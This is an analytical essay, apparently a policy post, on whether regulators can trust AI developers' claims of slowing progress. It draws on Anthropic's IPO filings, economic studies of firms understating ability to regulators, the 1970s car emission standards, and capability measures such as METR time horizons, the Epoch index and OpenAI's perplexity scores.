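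A manager's decision to issue a forecast can be as informative as the figure in it. In *Signaling Long-Term Information Using Short-Term Forecasts*, Heinle and colleagues (2025) found that firms that issued short-term earnings forecasts performed better for up to three years, even after accounting for their existing performance. Their explanation is that a forecast shows investors that the manager has relevant information. If she later stops forecasting, investors will suspect that she is hiding something, so a manager who expects trouble later is better off not starting.

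Dye's model of silence, applied to investors, shows how large this effect can be. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), investors will rate a firm's prospects at 0.41 if they think there is a 50 percent chance that its silent manager has a forecast. If the firm's past forecasts have raised that chance to 90 percent, investors will lower their rating to 0.24.

The same could apply to developers that regularly publish capability forecasts. If a developer had predicted its models' scores every six months and then stopped, regulators would have reason to ask why. Investors would suspect a plateau, but regulators should also consider that the company might be hiding an unexpectedly large gain from its rivals.

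### What Anthropic told investors

Before it filed, Anthropic said publicly that progress was fast and getting faster. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that scaling laws would probably lead to what he calls Powerful AI if they held for another year or two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from June 2026, states that "the rate at which AI models improve is accelerating." The company reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. It added that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

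Anthropic suggested the same thing in its offering documents, but in more careful language. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning that it might notice "a significant acceleration in our rate of development" only after it had happened. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) dates an amended version of the filing to November 2. That week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

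The wording is cautious, but the threshold makes this statement easier to test than Anthropic's claim in June. A developer meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall capability to rise twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI's own work must also be a plausible cause of the faster progress, rather than, for example, a larger supply of chips. An outsider with access to the company's records could investigate both conditions.

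Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She based this on a public report by METR, where she works, though she had not seen the unredacted version. If she is right, Anthropic said something might happen soon when it had already happened. American courts have sometimes found such wording misleading, including in a 2021 case about a security flaw at Alphabet, Google's parent company. But Anthropic could reasonably have disagreed about how much of the acceleration AI had caused, and a cautious lawyer would have preferred "may" in any case.

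One filing from one company can't establish a rule, but Anthropic was bolder in its essays than in the document for which it could be sued, as the liability rules would lead one to expect. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, urged readers to remember the coming share sale when looking at charts from Anthropic's investor presentations. The sale gave Anthropic a reason to exaggerate, yet the company told investors less than Cotra believed the evidence showed.

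The documents give little support to the idea of a plateau. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the original filing, describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. One of his ten main takeaways is that the company had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, and none is a warning that capability is leveling off.

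Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic had played down the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. He took the filing to mean that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too, a reading consistent with Amodei's September essay. A regulator who had heard only that Anthropic wanted to slow down could have learned from the filing that the company had no plan to do so alone.

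### A warning is not a forecast

Companies warn investors about a very wide range of risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing, including a dispute with the Pentagon, possible nationalization and harm to its chief executive's reputation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing, despite its length, contained little about the risks to everyone else.

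A regulator would learn almost nothing from a sentence such as "our future models may not improve as much as we expect" in a long list of risks. The company would include this warning whether or not it expected a plateau, because doing so has little downside and helps the company defend itself against lawsuits. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer has reached a plateau. If 98 percent of developers that have reached one include the warning, and so do 90 percent of the others, reading it should raise the regulator's estimate only to 21 percent.

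A change in the warnings can be much stronger evidence. Suppose that in a given year 30 percent of developers at a plateau add a new and specific warning about it, compared with 5 percent of other developers. On seeing such a warning, the same regulator should raise its estimate of the probability that the developer is at a plateau from 20 percent to 60 percent.

*Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, gives good evidence that changes of wording matter in company reports in general. It compares American companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones. Companies that changed their wording most tended to have worse share returns afterward, and changes to the risk section were especially informative. Investors were slow to notice, perhaps because few people compare one long report with another. A regulator could easily make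 this comparison for every publicly traded developer, though a new company like Anthropic has few old reports to compare.

The tense of a warning also matters. A developer that writes "returns from larger training runs may decline" is protecting itself against a future lawsuit. If it instead writes "returns from our last two training runs declined," it is making a factual statement that would hurt its share price and for which it could be liable. A regulator should take that statement seriously as a claim about larger training runs, and then ask what the developer's other methods are achieving.

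### Penalties for exaggeration and for modesty

US agencies have punished several companies for exaggerating what their AI could do, a practice that officials call "AI washing". In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data to help its AI pick investments. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders, but it did not fine the company. Presto had said that the system removed the need for human order-takers, when most orders still required human help.

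Larger frauds can bring criminal charges. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $42 million. They alleged that he had advertised an automated service while workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and that the true automation rate was effectively zero. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, acted against Workado, which had advertised 98 percent accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. Tests on general writing found 53 percent.

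Investigators could check these claims because they described what a product did at the time. A statement about how quickly research will progress is harder to disprove, and none of these cases involved one. The cases show that a developer takes a real risk if it claims a capability its product lacks, at least if someone examines the product.

Understating can also be illegal. In November 1963, geologists at the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled into an extraordinarily rich deposit of copper and zinc in Ontario. The company kept quiet while it bought the surrounding land. When rumors spread the following April, it said in a press release that they were exaggerated and that the drilling results were inconclusive. Four days later it announced a find of at least 25 million tons. A federal appeals court ruled in 1968 that a company could break Rule 10b-5 with a misleading press release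 even if it was not trading its own shares, and a lower court then found that this release was misleading.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a complaint from shareholders who said they had sold too cheaply because the manufacturer Basic repeatedly denied being in merger talks before it merged. A developer that publicly denied a major advance it had already made could face lawsuits on the same grounds. The risk would be greatest if it was buying back shares from employees, since it would then profit directly from a low price.

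The law restricts silence much less than misleading statements. Texas Gulf Sulphur had a legitimate reason not to announce its discovery while it was buying land, but it was wrong to deny the discovery. In a 2024 case involving Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court confirmed that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A developer may therefore keep a new training method secret, and a remark like "pre-training has plateaued" would be risky only if it misled investors about the company as a whole.

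These rules also protect shareholders, not the public. If officials postponed safety tests because of a false plateau claim but the share price didn't change, investors would have no losses to sue over. California's Senate Bill 53 comes closer to punishing such a claim, because it forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that has committed to spend hundreds of billions. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer could argue that a remark about the pace of research was not about catastrophic risk.

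## Do firms understate what they can do when a regulator is listening?

The law does little to deter a company from understating its abilities, so a regulator has to ask how often companies do it. Economists have mostly studied this question in older settings, such as factories in planned economies, manufacturers asking for tariffs and carmakers facing pollution limits. In these settings, officials relied on the firms' own information to decide how much to demand of them or help them.

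### The ratchet effect

If officials base next year's target on this year's performance, a firm has to weigh the reward for doing well now against the harder target that will follow, and it may hold back as a result. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described this way of setting targets as almost universal in economic planning.

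Suppose a factory could cut its emissions by 80 percent, but the regulator believes 50 percent is the most anyone can manage and sets the limit there. Going to 80 percent would cost the factory an extra $6 million a year, and customers who want a cleaner product would pay an extra $10 million, so the factory would gain $4 million in the first year. But the regulator would then know that 80 percent is possible and require it of everyone in the second year. Customers would stop paying extra for what every competitor offers, and the factory would still have the $6 million cost. Over two years it would lose $2 million by showing what it can do, so it stays at 50 percent.

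If the regulator could make a binding promise to leave the limit unchanged for both years, the factory would cut emissions by 80 percent because doing so would gain it $8 million. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) studied the more realistic case of a planner who cannot make such a promise, and found that firms may produce less than they could to avoid tougher schedules later. Officials also learn less, because firms of different ability tend to behave alike in the first period of Laffont and Tirole's (1988) two-period model. A regulator who sees every factory cut emissions by 50 percent can't tell which could have cut more.

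Large enough rewards for good performance can overcome the effect. If customers would pay the factory $15 million for a cleaner product, it would gain $9 million in the first year and lose $6 million in the second, so it would reveal its ability even though it expected a stricter rule. Competition can have a similar result. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran a laboratory experiment in which employers could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. Competition in the labor market nearly eliminated the ratchet effect, which was substantial without it.

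A firm in these models hides its ability by performing worse than it could. An AI developer may give up less to hide its ability, because it can use its best AI model inside the company and describe it modestly to everyone else. It loses the income from selling the AI model, but the AI model still helps its own researchers.

### Profits that fall during an investigation

Firms that want protection from imports have an unusually clear reason to look weak. American law allows an industry to ask for tariffs or quotas on the grounds that imports are injuring it, and the US International Trade Commission considers the industry's profits when it decides. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, examined 23 firms from five industries that sought this protection in the first half of the 1980s, including makers of cars, steel and shoes.

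Jones looked for signs that managers had pushed profits down. She concentrated on accruals, the part of a firm's profit that doesn't correspond to cash coming in or going out. Accruals include depreciation and managers' estimates of matters such as how many customers will fail to pay, so they leave room for judgment. From each firm's earlier years, Jones estimated an equation for its normal accruals:

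accruals = a + b₁ × (change in sales) + b₂ × (plant and equipment)

She divided every term by the firm's assets at the start of the year to compare large and small firms. Suppose a steelmaker has assets of $1 billion, and its history suggests that accruals, mostly depreciation, should lower its profit by $50 million. If they lower it by $80 million instead, the equation leaves $30 million unexplained, or 3 percent of assets. Researchers treat this remainder as a sign of managers' discretion.

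Jones found that the firms' accruals lowered their profits during the investigations by more than the equation predicted. Her study covered only 23 firms, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

Later evidence from Europe agrees with hers and gives a clearer idea of the amounts. Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, studied firms that had accused foreign competitors of selling at unfairly low prices. Welker described the preliminary results in an interview with QSB Insight, *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*. He said that unexplained accruals had raised profits by about 1 percent of assets in the years officials used as a baseline, and lowered them by about 1 percent in the years the firms claimed injury. At a firm with $1 billion in assets, annual profit would therefore appear to fall by about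 $20 million more between the two periods than the firm's business could explain.

Kothari, Leone and Wasley (2002), in *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures*, showed that equations like Jones's produce too many false alarms when a firm's performance has been unusually good or bad. A steelmaker that is losing customers to imports may have odd accruals because its business is in trouble, even if nobody manipulated them. They recommended subtracting the unexplained accruals of a firm in the same industry with a similar return on assets. When they applied this correction to an earlier study of firms that sold new shares, the apparent manipulation shrank.

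The accounting scholar Ray Ball went further in 2013 and condemned the belief that earnings management is rife. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) reports that he found the supposed amounts implausible and asked how academics could detect distortions that auditors, with far better information, had missed. Gerakos and colleagues nevertheless found some manipulation, using a method that relies on manipulation having to reverse eventually. If a firm exaggerates its bad debts this year, its profits will look better next year, when the customers pay.

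The European results are harder to dismiss as a false alarm, because the size of the understatement changed with the incentive. European officials calculate how far foreign firms have undercut prices and how large a tariff would remove the injury to local firms, and impose the smaller figure. Local firms understated their profits mostly in cases where the injury figure would probably set the tariff. They did so less when many firms had joined the complaint, since a firm that distorts its accounts bears the risk alone but shares the tariff's benefit with the others. When officials reviewed a tariff after five years to see whether it was helping, firms adjusted their reported profits upward. Poor business conditions could explain low accruals in general, but would less easily explain all of these differences.

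Firms that were raising money from shareholders or lenders understated their profits less. Welker reported that private firms, which have no share price to protect, understated theirs more. He suggested that trade officials look at indicators that do not come from the complaining firms.

The firms in these studies skewed their figures within the discretion that accounting rules allow. AI developers have more discretion, because auditors check a company's accounts against detailed standards, but no comparable standard specifies how much elicitation is enough before a developer reports that a model cannot do something.

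### Carmakers and the standards of 1975

In December 1970 the US Congress required new cars, by the 1975 model year, to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. Carmakers did not yet know how to do this. But Congress had some reason to distrust the industry's view of what was feasible. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. They settled without admitting guilt.

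The law let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), William Ruckelshaus, postpone the standards for a year if the carmakers had tried in good faith to meet them and showed that effective technology was not available. Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied for a postponement in the spring of 1972. Carmakers and their suppliers presented data from about 500 test cars fitted with several types of catalyst and other devices to clean the exhaust. Only one car had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply.

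Ruckelshaus refused the postponement anyway. He argued that the test results were hard to interpret and that, after suitable adjustments, they did not rule out success by 1975. His staff predicted a car's emissions after 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions after 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For Ford's cars, the average factor for hydrocarbons was 0.80, which meant that the exhaust would get cleaner as the car aged. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the matter, used 2.5. The limit was 0.41 grams per mile. A car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would pass with the EPA's factor, at 0.24, and fail with the academy's, at 0.75.

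The carmakers challenged the refusal, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (February 1973) the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The court agreed that the companies had to make the initial case, because they had the data on their own cars. But they had handed over all the results there were, and the EPA had only its own forecast to set against those results. The agency therefore had to show that its method was reliable, and it had never explained why it expected Ford's catalysts not to deteriorate. The judges also thought that a year's delay would do little environmental harm, while wrongly refusing it could damage an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs.

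Two months later Ruckelshaus gave the industry its extra year and set interim standards, a decision that Time called a compromise. In most of the country the interim limits were roughly four times the original ones.

Events soon contradicted the carmakers' more alarming statements. In early 1973 Ernest Starkman, a vice president of General Motors, had warned that putting catalysts on all its 1975 models might stop production completely. The company fitted them to nearly all those models and production continued. The average fuel economy of new American cars rose that year, partly because the catalysts let engineers tune engines for efficiency again. Honda had already shown the EPA a small car that met the original limits without a catalyst, and it later modified a Chevrolet Impala to do the same.

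This doesn't show that the carmakers lied to the EPA. The academy had also concluded that the necessary technology was not available at the time, though it thought the larger manufacturers might manage by 1975 if they could replace catalysts and get suitable fuel. The EPA made no finding of bad faith. The original limits also turned out to be hard to reach in mass production. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975) described the carmakers asking for another suspension, and the full hydrocarbon limit took effect only in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. By then manufacturers had a better device, the three-way catalyst, which firms outside the car industry had done most to develop.

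The companies seem to have tried very little, which is the most suspicious part of the record. Ruckelshaus complained that they rarely repeated a test even when a result was far out of line, and hardly ever explained why a device had failed. General Motors had concentrated on a different catalyst from the one the EPA judged most effective, so the agency had to predict how GM's cars would perform with equipment the company had not fitted to them. A company can truthfully report that it failed at something it did not try hard to do, and a regulator who checks only the report's accuracy will miss the lack of effort.

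### Why forecasts of cost run high

Environmentalists often cite the carmakers as proof that industry exaggerates the difficulty of every new rule. The best-known test of that belief, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000) by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared cost forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of the actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

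Much of the difference arose because fewer firms complied than expected, not because complying was easier than forecast. Suppose officials expect 1,000 factories to each install a $1 million filter, for a total of $1 billion. If only 600 do so, because some have closed and others ignore the rule, the total is $600 million, even though the forecast price of a filter was right. Harrington and his co-authors found that federal agencies' estimates of the cost per unit were often accurate, and that the wrong ones were too low about as often as too high. When fewer factories comply, a rule also does less good than expected.

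Most of these forecasts came from the agencies, which makes them hard to use as evidence that firms exaggerate. Agencies get much of their information from the firms they regulate, so the forecasts may include some of the firms' exaggeration. But an agency that wants its rule adopted has a reason to understate the rule's cost, which could partly offset that exaggeration.

Rules that let firms choose how to comply were an exception, and their costs per unit were consistently lower than forecast. Before the United States opened a market in permits to emit sulfur dioxide, some industry forecasts put the price as high as $1,500 a ton. In the market's first years, permits sold for less than $200. Power companies had found that they could buy low-sulfur coal from Wyoming, which had become much cheaper to ship after the government deregulated the railroads. An honest forecaster in 1989 could easily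 have missed this, since such a market is meant to reward solutions that nobody has thought of yet.

Officials may also soften a rule before it takes effect. If a carmaker had predicted in 1972 that the 1975 standards would add $300 to the price of a car, and the interim standards then added $150, it would seem to have exaggerated by a factor of two, even though its prediction might have been exactly right for the original standards. To judge the prediction fairly, a researcher would need to know what it would have cost to meet the original limits in 1975, but no carmaker had to meet them that year.

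These explanations account for much of the overestimation, so a general record of overestimated costs is weak evidence of deceit. The import-relief studies are more persuasive because they compare firms whose incentives differed. To study feasibility claims in a similar way, researchers would need to check whether a company was more pessimistic in front of a regulator than in its internal plans, but they seldom get to see those plans.

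### Firms that want a stricter rule

A firm may also want the regulator to believe that more is possible. In *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards* (2006), Steven Puller modeled an industry with few firms and a regulator who tightens the standard when better technology appears. A firm may then develop the technology partly to bring about a standard that costs its rivals more than it costs the firm.

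The factory that could cut emissions by 80 percent lost $2 million over two years by revealing its ability. Now suppose that its rivals could comply with the stricter limit only at great expense, and that the factory would gain customers worth $8 million from them in the second year. Revealing its ability would then earn the factory $4 million in the first year and $2 million in the second, so it would have a strong reason to show the regulator what it can do.

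Puller's firm really has the technology. Bluffing would be risky, because a firm that persuaded the regulator to set an impossible standard would have to meet it too. Suppliers run less risk. A catalyst manufacturer would sell more catalysts under a strict standard and would not have to certify any cars, so the EPA had reason to treat its optimism as carefully as the carmakers' pessimism.

Even a firm with a real lead might not gain from a strict rule. Ford was ahead of General Motors in 1972, and the judges worried that this could hurt it. If General Motors failed to meet the standards, the government would probably relax them at the last minute instead of closing the company. Ford would by then be equipped to build cleaner cars that drove worse and cost more, while General Motors sold cars without those drawbacks. Ford proposed interim limits about half as high as those for 1974 models,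 which may have been an attempt to burden General Motors or an offer of the strictest limits it was confident of meeting.

A leading AI developer that tells officials progress is fast and strict safeguards are practical may be describing what it sees, or it may want rules that weaker rivals can't afford. The rules would also bind the leader, which makes its statement somewhat more credible, unless it already meets them and its rivals don't.

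### Where AI developers fit

Firms have the most reason to understate their capabilities when a requirement depends on how capable they appear. Training-compute thresholds give them little reason to do so, because these measure only computation. But a low test score can save money for a company that contests the EU's presumption that its model poses systemic risk, or whose model is close to a capability threshold. A regulator should therefore worry more about a developer that understates what one model can do than about one that says the whole field is slowing down.

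Officials also can't promise AI developers that the rules will stay as they are, and both California and Europe expect to revise theirs. The White House tightened its control of the industry after the Claude Mythos announcement, which gave developers an example of the ratchet. Anthropic's choice to disclose what the model could do is evidence that developers don't always hide their capabilities, but its competitors could see that tighter control followed.

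Investors and customers are the main reason to expect less understatement from AI developers than from a steelmaker seeking a tariff. Customers pay for better models, and a company that needs many billions of dollars for computing can't easily tell investors that its research has stalled. In the factory example, these pressures are like raising the customers' extra payment far above $15 million. Godsell and colleagues' finding about firms that were raising capital supports this expectation, as do Anthropic's claims of fast progress before its share sale.

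That protection is weaker for internal models, because developers don't need to impress customers with them. It also depends on competition. If developers agreed on a maximum rate of progress, as Amodei has proposed, the fastest developer would gain by measuring its progress conservatively. The temptation would be strong near a threshold such as Anthropic's, a doubling of the pace of progress, where a small change in method could put a company on either side. Because there are only a few leading developers, each would also get a large share of the benefit if officials relaxed the rules, much like the European firms that complained in small groups.

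Investors also can't react to what a developer tells a regulator in private, so the developer risks very little by reporting disappointing test results there. The most likely understatement is therefore a narrow one in a technical submission, such as a low score on a test that the company's engineers did not try very hard to help the model pass.

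## Can outsiders tell whether progress is slowing?

Outsiders can test any model that a developer sells, so they can check a broad plateau claim without relying on the developer's figures. They know much less about internal models, and about pre-training, where usually only the developer has the data. They also have to choose a measure that fits the claim, because a rising test score doesn't contradict someone who said only that pre-training had stalled.

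| Claim | What could contradict it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to pre-training have fallen | New models' errors in predicting text, set against the computation used | Developers seldom publish either figure |
| Overall capability is rising more slowly | A capabilities index, or the length of tasks that models can complete | Covers mostly released models and tasks with checkable answers |
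| One method is taking over from another | Prediction errors and a capabilities index, side by side | Shows that something besides pre-training is working, but not what |
| A model is below a capability threshold | A direct test by skilled outsiders | Poor elicitation produces a low score |
| A developer is slowing down by choice | The computing it devotes to training | Outsiders rarely see this, and a lack of releases has many causes |

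### Tests that run out of questions

The simplest check is to give every new model the same test, which works until models get nearly everything right. Anthropic reports, for example, that AI systems' scores on a test of reproducing research results rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Later models will get about the same score on it, however much better they are.

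Progress seems to slow even before that point. Going from 50 to 75 percent halves a model's errors, and so does going from 90 to 95 percent, but the second improvement looks a fifth as large on a chart. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran into this problem with a software engineering benchmark. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, extra software that gives models tools and breaks up their work raised scores by almost 40 percent in late 2024, but the advantage later shrank. AISI couldn't tell whether such software had become less useful or the benchmark was nearly saturated.

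A capabilities index gets around saturation by combining many tests of different difficulty. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a statistical method called item response theory, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The method gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

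Here the constant k sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose k is 0.1 and two models have capabilities of 150 and 155. On an old test with a difficulty of 120, they score 95 and 97 percent, so they look almost the same. On a new test with a difficulty of 155, they score 38 and 50 percent. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can appear on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

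By this measure progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. It separately estimated that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

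An index can stay nearly flat for a year and then rise sharply, which makes it risky to infer a plateau from one. In Epoch AI's data, the best score was 125.8 in March 2023, with GPT-4, and 127.3 in April 2024, with a newer version of the same model. Someone who announced a plateau that month would have had a year of nearly flat scores as evidence, but o3 reached 146.8 a year later.

The index also has weaknesses. It covers only skills that have benchmarks, and its early scores are imprecise (GPT-4's could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 133). Its scale is also arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a rise from 150 to 170 might not matter as much in practice as the rise from 130 to 150. A small change in points per year is therefore poor evidence of either a slowdown or a speedup.

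### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, because it compares AI with the time that people need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

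chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour one. The two hours refer to how long a person would take, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

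This measure can also lack tasks long enough to test newer models. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. If the next three models had all been reported as "at least 16 hours", the chart would have gone flat for lack of longer tasks, even if AI had kept improving.

METR fixed this in November by adding much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate, from March 2025, was a doubling every seven months. Anyone claiming that overall capability had leveled off by late 2026 would have to account for this result.

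A developer would be harder to refute if it claimed only that AI's judgment still lags well behind its coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues saw improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but METR's evidence would still support the narrower claim.

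METR's time horizon data are better for judging a claim about pace than for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. Such an error would multiply all the horizons by the same amount, so it would not change the doubling time.

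The estimated pace could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and recent models would look less capable, which would, if anything, have hidden some of the acceleration. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

The most serious objection is that test tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap also widened, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts predict.

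Naam used horizons estimated from index scores rather than measured by METR, and these may exaggerate the gap. A large gap is still plausible, because METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people rather than programs judge the results. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do months of research unaided, but it doesn't support a plateau, because the real-work horizon was still growing.

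AISI's results are useful partly because it has no shares or AI products to sell. It has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, often with private questions that developers can't train their models to answer. It found that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and possibly faster. Models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent by mid-2025.

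These trends end with models from October 2025, and experts estimated how long the cybersecurity tasks take instead of timing people on them. AISI also says it probably underestimates what the best systems can do. Its data is therefore stronger evidence against a plateau claim than for one, because rapid gains found by an imperfect tester are real, but flat results might mean only that the tester's methods hadn't kept pace with the systems.

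### Why early growth looks the same either way

Most technologies eventually follow an S-curve, so the question is whether anyone can foresee the slowdown. Suppose one time horizon starts at one minute and doubles every period forever. Two others start at almost the same pace but follow S-curves, with ceilings of 1,000 minutes and 100 minutes. With a ceiling of K minutes, the horizon after n periods is K / (1 + (K − 1)/2ⁿ) minutes.

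| Periods | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After four periods the horizons are 16, 15.8 and 13.9 minutes, and ordinary measurement error could easily exceed the differences between them. By the tenth period, however, one of these technologies has almost stopped improving, while another has passed 1,000 minutes and is still doubling. The slowdown is hard to see early because the growth rate on an S-curve falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, it has dropped by only a tenth.

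An S-curve fitted to early data will have a ceiling, but a tiny change in the data can move that ceiling enormously. METR gives this as its reason for not fitting an S-curve, and adds that it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). In February they fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found that its turning point had already passed, on June 6, 2025. After the turning point an S-curve still rises, but by less and less each month. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and emphasized that they were not making a firm forecast of their own.

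Ge and colleagues' S-curve did fit better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But squared error favors a curve that matches the last few points, where the horizons are longest. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10 percent adds a squared error of 256, while missing a 4-minute horizon by 100 percent adds only 16. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10 percent miss counts the same at any length. The S-curve also had an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits were not strictly comparable.

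Later results rule out the simple S-curve. Such a curve is halfway to its ceiling at the turning point. GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed turning point, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly be above four and a half hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours the following spring. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, but that can't plausibly account for such a large gap. METR's original exponential was also too low. Starting from GPT-5 and doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only about five hours by April 2026.

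The paper's second model treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model that comes out of pre-training and one for reasoning. Growth in the second can offset flattening in the first, so the result looks exponential for as long as new methods keep arriving. The fit put the turning point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The November results show no slowdown after June, and base models have since improved quickly. Still, Ge and colleagues were right that a smooth exponential may depend on a series of separate breakthroughs, and past results can't show whether the next one will come.

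### OpenAI opens its books on pre-training

Until November 2026, outsiders had almost no way to check claims about pre-training. That changed on November 22, when OpenAI published pre-training scores for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) described the panic that preceded the release. METR had reported that research at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, and a mathematician there had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased model.

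The score is based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. Researchers usually report the logarithm, which they call the loss:

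loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on through N tokens. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is standard, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent on average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent. (The average here is a geometric one.)

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argued that most of what modern AI can do comes from this ability to predict, and that methods applied afterward mainly harness it. He proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measures, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) saw this as an answer to a question that Amodei's September essay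 had left open, which was how to measure the pace that companies were supposed to limit.

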